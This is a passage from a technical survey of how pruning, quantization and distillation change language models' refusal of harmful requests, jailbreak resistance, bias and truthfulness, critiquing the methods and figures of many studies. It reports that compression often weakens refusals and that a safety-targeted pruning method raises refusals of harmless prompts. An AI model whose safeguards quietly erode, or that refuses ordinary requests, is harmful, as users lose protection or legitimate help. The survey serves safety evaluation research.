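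These measurements show that attention and refusal changed together, but they don't establish that one caused the other. With only three pruning ratios, the two peaks could easily coincide by chance. The measure also leaves out attention from the answer's tokens, although the mixture-of-experts experiments suggest that the first answer token largely determines whether a model refuses. A more direct test would be to sharpen an unpruned model's attention and count its refusals.

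The perplexity evidence has a similar weakness. When the two models assigned similar perplexity to a harmful task on its own, the pruned model assigned higher perplexity than the unpruned one to the same task inside a jailbreak template. The researchers conclude that pruning makes the model more sensitive to unnatural text. But pruning also raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text by 3.1%, and a model that had become slightly worse at predicting all text would show the same pattern. Even if pruning did raise perplexity on jailbreak templates in particular, a model can assign a prompt low probability and still comply with it.

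For the regression simulation, the researchers generated data with strongly correlated inputs and fitted a coefficient to each input by least squares. They then set the 30% of coefficients with the lowest Wanda scores to zero. When inputs are strongly correlated, least squares can give them large coefficients that cancel out in the training data but not in new data, so removing some of these coefficients can reduce the error. The pruned regression had a lower average test error than the unpruned one in 11 of 12 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The largest improvement was about 2%.

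The simulation suggests that Wanda can reduce overfitting in a linear model, but it involves no refusals or jailbreaks. Its figures also don't fit the description of how the researchers produced them. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples, least squares should have an expected test error of

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)=0.04\left(1+\frac{20}{979}\right)\approx 0.041$$

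in the simplest setting, provided that the training and test data come from the same distribution. The paper reports 1.48, so the simulation must differ from its description in some way.

If pruning acted as regularisation in the language model, we might expect some improvement on ordinary tests too. At 20% pruning, two of Llama's seven ability scores rose by about half a point or less, and the other five fell. These results don't support the regularisation explanation, but they don't refute it either, because the benefit might appear only on unfamiliar prompts.

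*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a paper on running language models on local devices, proposes the opposite mechanism, in which pruning shrinks the distance between harmless and adversarial prompts in the model's internal representations so that the model can no longer tell them apart. Researchers could test both accounts by measuring this distance at several pruning ratios and comparing it with refusal rates. Chhabra and Khalili came closest to this test. They found that pruned models still had a direction separating harmful from harmless requests, but they pruned half the weights, far more than the 20% at which Llama-2 improved.

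### Measurements in other models

In 2025, security researchers tested an otherwise unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on 300 harmful prompts. The attack success rate was 7.7% before pruning, 9.3% with Wanda at 20%, and 25.0% with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. The increase with Wanda amounts to about five answers, too few to show whether light pruning helps or harms. The rate fell only with magnitude pruning at 50%, to 5.7%, but that model could not solve any of the coding or mathematics problems, which makes it similar to the other examples of damaged models that look safe.

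The large rise under the 2:4 pattern fits Chhabra and Khalili's finding that Llama-2-7B-chat answered more jailbreaks after half its weights were pruned. Hasan and colleagues used the same model. Structured pruning has also reduced refusal, most clearly when Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four small models.

None of these experiments repeats the original one, which pruned only attention weights, and at most 30% of them. Their results are compatible with a small benefit from very light pruning in Llama-2-7B-chat, but they give developers no reason to expect that benefit in other models or at the pruning ratios that make compression worthwhile.

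### Removing weights chosen for harmful output

Pruning can make a model much safer when researchers choose the weights for that purpose. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights that are more active when a model writes harmful answers than when it writes safe ones. They gave the model a range of prompts and used a safety classifier to sort its answers into safe and unsafe. They then computed a version of the Wanda score on each set, counting only activity during the answer and ignoring the prompt. The ratio of the two scores determines which weights to remove:

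$$I=\frac{S'_{\text{unsafe}}}{S'_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. At each step, the method picks a weight matrix with a high total score, sets 10% of its weights to zero, and then recomputes the scores. It stops once it has removed about 3% of the model's parameters. The better of its two versions, beam search, keeps five partly pruned models at each step. This version is meant to favour models that predict safe answers well and unsafe answers badly, although the selection rule as printed would do the reverse.

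The table gives results before and after pruning with beam search. Another language model scored the quality of answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
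| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B variant | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Harmful answers fell sharply in all six models. The success rates of four automated jailbreak attacks on Mistral-7B also fell, from between 46% and 54% to between 0.7% and 22%.

Pruning reduced usefulness more than the paper's description of "minimal utility loss" suggests. Five of the six models refused more harmless prompts, and Gemma-7B refused about two thirds of them after pruning. In Mistral-7B, refusals of harmful requests rose by 37.5 points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose by 23.3 points. The gap between the two rates grew from 33 to 47 points, so the model did become better at separating harmful from harmless requests, but much of the rise in refusals came from a general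 tendency to refuse more prompts of both kinds.

Unlike the other models, the Llama-3 variant refused fewer harmless prompts after pruning. This may be because earlier fine-tuning had broken its safety training. It also lost more answer quality than any other model in the table.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the classifier. Si and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 both to label the answers that guided pruning and to count harmful answers afterwards, so the method could have favoured harmful answers that this classifier misses. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with Llama Guard 4 on 84% of cases, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether they disagreed more often after pruning.

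The pruned Mistral-7B predicted harmful prompts about as well as before, which suggests that it still understood them. It assigned a lower probability to the first token of a harmful answer and a higher probability to refusal phrases.

Si and colleagues' pruning is a safety intervention, much like the training method of Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, not a side effect of compression. They used labelled harmful answers to choose which weights to remove, which ordinary pruning does not do, and selected the final model partly for its low rate of harmful answers. They did not compare it with a model that had lost 3% of its weights to ordinary Wanda, which would have measured the side effect directly.

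Even with labelled answers, the weights had to be selected carefully. Removing 3% of them in a single pass, spread evenly over the model, reduced harmful answers only to 11.2% and lowered answer quality from 8.07 to 2.70. Wei and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusal by removing a similar share of weights, so a developer can infer little about safety from the pruning ratio alone.

Targeted pruning can also reduce harm without strengthening refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, researchers removed weights linked to harmful content, trained the models on 30 harmful examples, and supplied the opening words of each harmful answer. The pruned models often continued with numbered steps and relevant vocabulary but left out the details needed to act on them. A test that counts only refusals would not detect this improvement.

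The method that Si and colleagues describe may be closer to structured pruning than it appears. A weight's size is in both the numerator and denominator of their ratio, so it almost cancels out if $\epsilon$ is small. All the weights leaving the same input would then have nearly the same score, and the method would tend to remove them together. In an MLP's down matrix, this would delete whole neurons. The paper doesn't report whether the removed weights formed such groups. If they did, a developer could delete those neurons and get a smaller model with the same behaviour.

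## Trustworthiness benchmarks of compressed models

Several research groups have tested compressed models on fairness, privacy, ethics, robustness to altered inputs and occasionally refusal, usually under the name "trustworthiness". Their benchmarks compare pruning with quantization on the same models, which refusal experiments rarely do. But nearly all the pruned models they test have scattered weights set to zero rather than whole components removed, and the overall scores can hide large losses on individual behaviours.

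### Two studies from 2024

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) compared pruned and quantized models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models quantized to 4 bits behaved much like the originals, while models with half their weights pruned were clearly worse. The pruning was unstructured or semi-structured, so it removed individual weights rather than whole heads, neurons or layers.

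Xu and colleagues evaluated each kind of harm separately instead of using a single trustworthiness score. They compressed the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and of Tülu 2, an instruction-trained model built on Llama 2. They made 35 compressed versions of each of the four models. Four pruning methods, each applied at six ratios from 10% to 60% and in the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns, produced 32 of these, and three quantization methods produced the other three. They did not test structured pruning.

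The models continued provocative prompts, and a classifier scored the text for toxicity. In the stereotyping tests, the models chose between answers. One of these tests, BBQ, includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't settle, such as which of two people committed a crime. The right answer to these questions is "unknown", and the bias score is the share of answers that pick the person who fits a stereotype.

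Toxicity scores fell as pruning increased. In Llama-2-13B with magnitude pruning, they dropped almost to zero because the output was no longer language. Under the other three pruning methods, stereotyping stayed about the same or rose. The stereotyping test only asks a model to pick an answer, so a model that has lost the ability to write can still show a stereotype and is less likely to earn a good score just because it is damaged.

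Even the stereotyping score combined changes in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues quantized Llama-2-13B to 8 bits, its bias score rose by 9.4 points on questions about age and fell by 1.2 on questions that combine race and gender.

### Which benchmarks include structured pruning

Only two of the other benchmarks include structured pruning. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Pruner, and *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested two Minitron models, which NVIDIA had pruned and then distilled. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excluded structured pruning because, without retraining, it often damages a model badly. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) pruned only individual weights, as did Yang, Cao and colleagues in their jailbreak tests of reasoning models. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and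 Li, 2025) replaced each large matrix with smaller ones instead of pruning.

| Study | Main parent models | Compression | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | LLM-Pruner, SparseGPT and Wanda at a nominal 50%; 8-bit quantization | Robustness, truthfulness |
| Von Rad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT and Wanda at 50%; 4-bit and 8-bit quantization; distilled models about half the size | Refusal, jailbreaks, over-refusal, fairness, robustness, privacy, ethics, truthfulness |
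| Lin and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and smaller models | SparseGPT and Wanda, unstructured, 4:8 and 2:4; quantization to 3, 4 and 8 bits | Ethics, privacy, robustness, fairness |
| Rath and Maliakkal | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini | Random, magnitude and Wanda pruning at 10% to 70% | Stereotyping |
| Asante and colleagues | Llama-2-13B base, Qwen2.5-7B | Three kinds of low-rank factorisation | Privacy, robustness, ethics, fairness |

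Low-rank factorisation, like structured pruning, makes the stored matrices smaller. It replaces an $n\times m$ matrix with two matrices that have $r(n+m)$ weights in total. If the original is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 1,024, the count falls from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. Every head and neuron remains, but the product of the two matrices has rank at most $r$, which restricts the connections between them.

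Asante and colleagues found that these models were no more likely to leak their training data but were worse at protecting personal details that users had mentioned in conversation. Fairness declined, as did moral judgement when the models had no examples to follow, though giving them examples partly restored their moral judgement.

Robustness generally improved, but the measure could make a damaged model look robust. It is the drop in a model's accuracy between original sentences and deliberately altered ones, so a smaller drop counts as better. A model reduced to guessing would score the same on both and show no drop. The "jailbreaking" test in that study adds a jailbreak instruction and asks whether an action is wrong, so unlike the usual jailbreak tests, it doesn't measure whether the model would help with a harmful request.

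### How an average can mislead

Lin and colleagues took their tests from TrustLLM, a published collection that von Rad and colleagues also used, and averaged each model's scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, pruned by Wanda in the 2:4 pattern without retraining, show that this average can hide large differences between the individual scores.

| | Unpruned | Pruned | Change in points |
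|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.29 | 59.61 | −21.68 |
| Privacy | 49.16 | 42.22 | −6.94 |
| Robustness | 71.62 | 47.27 | −24.35 |
| Fairness | 36.03 | 72.04 | +36.01 |
| Overall | 59.52 | 55.29 | −4.23 |

Ethics, privacy and robustness fell by an average of 17.7 points. The overall score fell by only 4.2, because fairness doubled:

$$\frac{-21.68-6.94-24.35+36.01}{4}\approx-4.2.$$

The average also hides large differences between two models pruned with Wanda. The unstructured model scored 55.38 overall and the 2:4 model scored 55.29, but the unstructured model scored 17.6 points higher on ethics, 13.8 higher on robustness and 9.3 higher on privacy.

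It is doubtful that the 2:4 model became fairer. Von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B in the same pattern with the same method, and its overall score on their fairness test fell by about 6%. In one part of the test, the model is told to state a preference between social groups and scores well if it doesn't comply. The unpruned model scored 0 on this part and the pruned one scored 44. The researchers attribute this gain to the pruned model's weaker ability to follow instructions. A similar effect could explain the rise Lin and colleagues measured, since their fairness score also includes a preference test.

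Fairness distorts the overall scores of quantized models too. When Lin and colleagues quantized Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits with AWQ, its robustness fell by 7.6 points and its privacy score by 3.6, but its overall score rose by 0.1 because fairness rose by 13.2. Among unpruned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.9 overall and Qwen2.5-7B only 55.2, because the smaller model scored 71.8 on fairness and the larger one 28.3. The larger model did slightly better on the other three measures combined.

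### Stereotyping and the answer "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal looked at stereotyping more closely, running each of 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. The table gives their results for Wanda, which prunes individual weights. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that were stereotyped.

| Model | Stereotyped answers: unpruned → 50% → 70% pruned | "Unknown" answers: unpruned → 70% | Stereotyped share of other answers: unpruned → 70% |
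|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% → 6.5% → 33.2% | 92.9% → 33.7% | 92% → 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% → 51.9% → 40.5% | 60.5% → 26.5% | 71% → 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% → 14.4% → 38.1% | 79.8% → 27.0% | 74% → 52% |

At 70% pruning, all three models gave more stereotyped answers, but mainly because they said "unknown" much less often. When they named a group, they favoured the stereotype less than before. Gemma's answers split almost evenly between the three options, as random guessing would produce.

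Mistral at 50% pruning is more worrying. It gave the stereotyped answer more than half the time, which is far above the one third expected from guessing and 83.7% more often than before pruning. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have seen little sign of a problem. This happened only in Mistral. In Gemma, 50% pruning raised perplexity by 46.5% but left stereotyping unchanged. Perplexity was a poor guide to bias in both models, since it understated the change in Mistral and overstated it in Gemma.

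### Refusal in the distilled Minitron models

Von Rad and colleagues provide the most relevant results for structured pruning, because theirs is the only benchmark in the table that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They tested two Minitron models with roughly half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, one narrower and the other with half as many layers. Both went through distillation after pruning.

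The safety score combines refusal of harmful requests, handling of XSTest's harmless prompts, and resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers express each result as a percentage of the parent model's and average the three, so the parent scores 100. Higher figures are better in every column.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts | Jailbreaks resisted | Safety score |
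|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 87.0% | 57.0% | 87.0% | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 77.9% | 61.5% | 91.0% | 100.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 65.0% | 91.0% | 95.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.1% | 59.5% | 77.9% | 98.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 88.7% | 62.0% | 37.0% | 84.4 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 36.0% | 66.5% | 87.9% | 86.4 |
| Minitron, narrower | 35.6% | 63.0% | 87.9% | 84.2 |

The narrower Minitron refused only 41% as many harmful requests as its parent, but its safety score was still 84:

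$$\frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{35.60}{86.97}+\frac{63.00}{57.00}+\frac{87.90}{86.97}\right)\approx 84.$$

As with the combined score in the layer-removal study, better results on harmless prompts partly cancel out the lost refusals.

The jailbreak figures are too unreliable to offset that loss. When the researchers checked the automatic judge by hand, it had graded only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers correctly, but all 13 answers to plain harmful requests. Also, 13 of the 19 jailbreak scores published for the two model families match a refusal score in the same table to two decimal places, and the matching score often belongs to a different model. The two tests use different prompts, so a copying error seems more likely than coincidence.

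These figures also affect one of the study's main conclusions, that general performance does not predict safety. Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the share of performance a model kept and its safety score. A simple average of their four performance scores reproduces that number. Replacing the safety score with the share of refusals kept gives a correlation of about 0.83, so in their data, models that lost more ability usually lost more refusal too.

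The Minitron models don't follow this pattern. The narrower one kept 67% of its parent's overall performance, about the same as the 66% that Llama kept after Wanda pruned half its weights. But it kept 41% of refusals, while the Wanda-pruned Llama kept 90%. On knowledge tests alone, the narrower Minitron kept 95% of its parent's performance.

It is unclear whether pruning caused this loss. Von Rad and colleagues mostly used instruction-trained models but don't specify whether the Minitron models were among them. If these were base models, they had no safety training of their own, and comparing them with an aligned parent is weak evidence about the effect of pruning. A 36% refusal rate would not be unusual for a base model, judging by the newer ones described earlier.

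Another distilled model in the benchmark lost much less of its parent's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Low-Rank Clone, which learns how to compress the parent's weights during distillation instead of deleting components beforehand, reduced Qwen2.5-7B by 43%. The smaller model refused 81.2% of harmful requests, compared with 91.0% for its parent. Distillation therefore doesn't always remove most refusals, though the two cases differ in parent, method and training data.

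The Minitron models kept 79% to 84% of their parent's robustness score and 82% to 86% of its ethics score. Their privacy scores look worst, at 62% and 70%, but the published averages treat disclosing private email addresses as good behaviour. Reversing those entries raises the scores to about 76% and 82%.

### Why LLM-Pruner scored well

Yang, He and colleagues found that LLM-Pruner, a structured pruning method, preserved trustworthiness better than the unstructured methods SparseGPT and Wanda. LLM-Pruner scored 94.09 for trustworthiness, where 100 means no change from the parent model, and the other two scored below 90. The researchers conclude that a method can preserve trustworthiness well even if it preserves performance badly.

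The actual pruning ratios differed, however. The researchers set every method to 50%, but LLM-Pruner reduced the stored size of Llama-2-7B by 46% and of Llama-3-8B by only 33%. On Llama-2-7B, it cut computation by 40%, compared with 49% for the unstructured methods. The researchers also describe LLM-Pruner as needing retraining, whereas SparseGPT and Wanda do not. Some of its advantage may therefore come from lighter pruning or from the retraining.

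The score also covers a narrow range of behaviour. It combines TruthfulQA with AdvGLUE, a set of language classification tasks whose sentences have been altered to cause mistakes. Neither benchmark includes harmful requests, so the score doesn't measure refusal.

Pruning badly damaged the models in other respects. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the pruned Llama-2-7B scored 24.2%, and Llama-3-8B fell from 61.4% before pruning to 29.9% after. Guessing may also have raised the pruned models' robustness scores, since even the unpruned Llama-2-7B scored only 50.5% on the ordinary version of one two-way classification task, where guessing gives 50%.

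The way the researchers combine the two ratios also favours uneven results. They take the square root of the average of the squares, which gives more weight to the larger ratio. A model that kept 60% of its truthfulness and somehow scored 120% on robustness would get

$$100\times\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2+1.2^2}{2}}\approx 95,$$

although the ordinary average is 90.

### Pruning compared with quantization

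The most common conclusion in these benchmarks is that quantization preserves trustworthiness better than pruning. The evidence is fairly consistent for weight-level pruning at about 50%. In the results from von Rad and colleagues, the six quantized models refused plain harmful requests 97% to 102% as often as their parent models, while the eight models pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda refused them 68% to 94% as often.

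Lin and colleagues applied both quantization and pruning to only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score for ethics, privacy and robustness fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points after 4-bit quantization and by 1.7 to 5.5 points after pruning. This average excludes the fairness score, which was erratic.

Quantization sometimes does more damage than pruning. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the 4-bit quantization method AWQ reduced the quality of Tülu-2-7B's answers from 5.93 to 3.43 on a ten-point scale, a lower score than some pruned versions received. GPTQ, another 4-bit method, reduced it only to 5.68. Abbas and colleagues found that quantization can also weaken refusal in very small models.

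Rath and Maliakkal make a stronger claim, that pruning poses a "categorically greater risk" than quantization, but their comparison is uneven. They found that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions drew at least one stereotyped answer after 70% pruning. They compared this with another group's finding that quantization switched up to 21% of answers between biased and unbiased, in either direction. The two findings rest on different measures and models, and few developers would prune 70% of a model's weights without retraining. At 50% pruning, the share of previously unbiased questions that drew at least one stereotyped answer was 41% for Mistral, but 8% for Phi and 1% for Gemma.

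The kinds of compression also save very different amounts of memory. Von Rad and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Stored size | GPU memory in use | Speed relative to unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 15.0 GB | 20.4 GB | 1.0 |
| 50% unstructured pruning | 15.0 GB | 20.4 GB | 1.0 |
| 2:4 pruning | 15.0 GB | 20.4 GB | 1.7 |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.4 GB | 10.5 GB | 0.9–1.0 |
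| 8-bit quantization (SmoothQuant) | 8.5 GB | 20.3 GB | 1.3 |
| Minitron | 8.5 GB | 13.7 GB | 1.7–1.9 |

Unstructured pruning saved no memory and almost no time, and Rath and Maliakkal found the same on Apple hardware. A developer who wants a smaller model so has little reason to choose it over quantization, whatever its effect on safety. Structured pruning is a stronger alternative. The 4-bit models need about a third less storage than the Minitron models, but the Minitron models processed tokens almost twice as fast in a test with long prompts and answers of only 16 tokens. Lin and colleagues point out that when a model writes for one user at a time, its speed often depends on how quickly the hardware can read the weights from memory, and smaller 4-bit weights help with that.

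The comparison may overstate how well 4-bit quantization preserves general ability. Von Rad and colleagues report knowledge scores for Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ that are identical to those Yang, He and colleagues had published for Llama-3-8B at 8 bits. The near-perfect knowledge retention on Llama may therefore come from 8-bit quantization, which is milder. The Qwen2.5-7B figures don't have this problem, and there the 4-bit models kept about 99% of their knowledge score but as little as 91% of their instruction-following score.

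It is much less certain whether quantization also preserves trustworthiness better than structured pruning with retraining, because most of the pruned models in these benchmarks were not retrained, and retraining can change the comparison. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B either before or after instruction training. The models pruned afterwards scored 2.1 to 4.1 for answer quality. Those pruned beforehand scored 5.0 to 5.3, not far below the 5.7 of the model quantized with GPTQ. Toxicity was very low in both groups, but the models pruned before instruction training showed more stereotyping overall, despite their better answers.

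The Minitron results are not enough to compare pruning with quantization because it is unclear whether those models had any safety training. A fair test would start with one aligned model, compress it to the same size by each method, include refusals in the retraining data, and compare the results on harmful and harmless requests. It could also include models that are pruned and then quantized, since developers can combine the methods but these benchmarks test them only separately.

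## Whether pruned models stay truthful

Refusal tests don't measure whether the answers a model gives are true. Several pruning studies measure truthfulness separately, and a few report that it improves after pruning. The best-documented improvement, in the Llama-3.2 models that Martra pruned, probably comes from the test's scoring method.

### Four meanings of honesty

Researchers use "honesty" and "truthfulness" for at least four different things, and each needs its own kind of test.

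| What an honest model does | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|
| Knows the facts | Knowledge questions, such as those in MMLU |
| Avoids repeating common falsehoods | TruthfulQA |
| Expresses fitting confidence | Comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right |
| Avoids saying what it has reason to think false | Tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of deception |

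A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It may have learned that people use their whole brain but still repeat the myth that they use only a tenth, because the myth is common in its training text. Another model may know little but say so when asked. Pruning studies have mostly measured what models know and whether they repeat common falsehoods.

### TruthfulQA scores in the Llama-3.2 models

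Martra tested the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B at seven widths, from the full model down to one with 60% of the MLP neurons removed from every layer. He did not retrain the pruned models. The 13 tests cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, language, truthfulness and instruction following. Base models have had no safety training, so the results show how pruning affects abilities learned in pretraining.

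He used two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. In MC1, each question has one true answer, and the model earns a point if it gives that answer a higher probability than any false one. In MC2, a question can have several true answers $T$ and several false ones $F$, and the score is the share of probability that falls on the true ones:

$$\mathrm{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid \text{question})}{\sum_{a\in T\cup F}P(a\mid \text{question})}.$$

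| Neurons removed | 1B: MMLU | 1B: MC1 | 1B: MC2 | 3B: MMLU | 3B: MC1 | 3B: MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.561 | 0.250 | 0.392 |
| 10% | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.403 | 0.433 | 0.220 | 0.377 |
| 20% | 0.266 | 0.242 | 0.415 | 0.291 | 0.239 | 0.430 |
| 30% | 0.261 | 0.245 | 0.425 | 0.231 | 0.261 | 0.439 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.430 | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.448 |
| 50% | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.431 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.439 |
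| 60% | 0.255 | 0.238 | 0.466 | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.457 |

In both models, MC2 rose as MMLU fell towards 0.25, the score for guessing. The correlation was −0.864 in the 3B model (p = 0.012) and −0.676 in the 1B model, where it was not statistically significant. The 1B correlation depends entirely on the unpruned version. Among the six pruned 1B models it is close to zero, because MMLU dropped to about chance after the first cut while MC2 kept rising.

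The 3B model is more informative because it had more knowledge to lose. After the lightest pruning, the closest to what a developer might release, its MMLU, MC1 and MC2 scores all fell. MC2 rose above its original level only at 20% pruning, by which point MMLU had lost almost 90% of its margin above chance. If pruning had made the model better at rejecting falsehoods, we might expect some sign of it before the model lost most of its knowledge.

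### How a damaged model gains MC2 points

In the revised version of his paper, Martra interprets the rise in MC2 as a scoring effect. He suggests that pruning makes the model less confident, so it spreads its probability more evenly over the answers, which raises its MC2 score. He still groups MC2 with the abilities that survive pruning.

Suppose a question has three true answers and four false ones, and one of the false answers is a popular myth. In this example, an unpruned model assigns the myth four times the probability of each true answer, and each true answer four times the probability of each other false answer. Suppose pruning leaves this order unchanged but reduces both ratios from four to two. The table shows the probability of each answer.

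| Model | The myth | Each true answer | Each other false answer | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 52% | 13% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Less confident, same order | 31% | 15% | 8% | 0.46 |
| No knowledge at all | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0.43 |

The second model still gives the myth a higher probability than any true answer, yet it scores higher than the first. The third model gives every answer the same probability and scores 3/7, or 0.43, which also beats the first. On MC1, the first two models would both get the question wrong.

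Martra's MC1 results fit this explanation. In the 1B model, MC1 rose only from 0.234 in the full model to 0.238 in the smallest pruned version, and a real gain in truthfulness should have raised it more. But the flat scores don't show that pruning preserved truthfulness, because guessing among four options would score 0.25, and the full model's score therefore had little room to fall. With 817 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about 0.03, which could hide a modest change.

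Results for the instruction-trained 1B model support the same interpretation. Its MC2 score was 0.438 before pruning, 0.437 with 40% of the neurons removed and 0.444 with 60% removed, even though the model had lost nearly all its mathematical ability by 40%. At 60%, the pruned base model scored higher than the pruned instruction-trained one. Because the MC2 score barely changed while most other abilities collapsed, it is weak evidence that the model can still distinguish true statements from false ones.

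A damaged model usually won't spread its probability evenly across the answers, so we can't work out the MC2 score of a model with no knowledge just by counting true and false answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favours short answers unless the test corrects for length. Researchers could estimate the no-knowledge score by scoring the same answers with the question removed. If a pruned model scores no better with the question than without it, its MC2 score does not measure its truthfulness.

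### The gain in instruction following

Martra also found that pruning improved instruction following in the base models. On IFEval, the 1B model's score rose from 0.104 to 0.152 with 40% of its neurons removed, and the 3B model's rose from 0.094 to 0.131 with 10% removed. Their highest scores were 0.181 and 0.165, which are relative gains of up to 75%, but the unpruned models followed only about one instruction in ten.

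Martra suggests that regularisation may explain the gain. Some format rules, such as a word limit, may also be easy to satisfy by accident, so any change in how a model writes could raise its score. The 1B model certainly got worse at language. At the 40% setting, its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 5.75 to 90. The same pruning cut the IFEval score by more than half in the instruction-trained model, which had real skill at following instructions.

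Martra says the pattern is specific to his way of choosing neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons this way raised LAMBADA perplexity from 5.4 to 18, while removing the same share using the three other weight-based scores raised it to between 407 and 1,523. He reports only perplexity for those three, so their effect on IFEval and TruthfulQA is unknown. He did not compare scores based on the model's activations, which most width-pruning methods use.

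### Truthfulness in written answers

Xu and colleagues used the version of TruthfulQA in which a model writes its own answers, so it can't gain points by spreading probability over a list of answers. They showed each model six example questions with answers before the test questions. One classifier judged whether each of the model's answers was true, and another judged whether it was informative. Their main score counts only answers that are both, so a model can't do well by declining to comment.

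Their comparison of pruning before and after instruction training did not use structured pruning, but it usefully tests whether later training restores truthfulness. The table gives the range across four pruning methods, each in an unstructured and a 4:8 version.

| Version | True and informative answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained, uncompressed | 57.7% |
| Quantized | 55.3% to 57.8% |
| Pruned after instruction training | 29.7% to 57.5% |
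| Pruned before instruction training | 35.5% to 42.0% |

Instruction training after pruning made the models' answers much better in general, but no more truthful. Pruned models that had this training averaged 38% on TruthfulQA, and the other pruned models averaged 40%. Better answers that are no more truthful are worrying because users are less likely to notice a falsehood in a fluent answer. The same could happen when a developer prunes neurons and then retrains on general instructions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

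The TruthfulQA figures are noisy, however. The publicly released Tülu-2-7B scored 32.3%, while the researchers' own version, trained on the same data, scored 57.7%, a gap about as large as most of the drops after pruning. With Wanda, the 4:8 model scored higher than the unstructured one (48.8% against 41.9%), although it was worse on every measure of ability. Tülu-2-13B scored 44.4% with half its weights pruned by one method and 55.6% after 8-bit quantization, which fits the pattern of quantization doing less damage than pruning.

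### Truthfulness in the Minitron models

Von Rad and colleagues tested structurally pruned models on a wider set of truthfulness tasks. In the table, the first results column covers questions a model answers from its own knowledge, and the second covers claims about science, health, climate and COVID-19 that it has to check. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Own knowledge | Checking claims | TruthfulQA |
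|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 51.8 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 34.3 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 13.0 | 50.4 | 1.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 48.0 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 27.8 | 46.2 | 21.0 |
| Minitron, narrower | 21.5 | 35.1 | 14.2 |

Both Minitron models scored much lower than their parent on all three, and the narrower one did worse than the shallower one. But much of this drop may come from failing to answer as instructed. On CODAH, a multiple-choice test of common sense and one of the own-knowledge tests, the narrower Minitron scored 35, compared with the parent's 74. On HellaSwag, another test of common sense, it scored 74.0, compared with the parent's 79.1. HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, while in the own-knowledge tests a judge had to read the model's answers. The model seems to have kept most of its common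 sense but often failed to give a usable answer.

The TruthfulQA column supports the same conclusion. The 2:4 model's 1.7% is about 6 correct answers out of 352. The researchers did not use a language-model judge for this test, so they presumably matched the output against a fixed set of options. Random choices would then have scored far higher, so the model must mostly have failed to choose an option. Severe damage raised TruthfulQA scores in Martra's study but brought them close to zero here because the two studies score the test differently.

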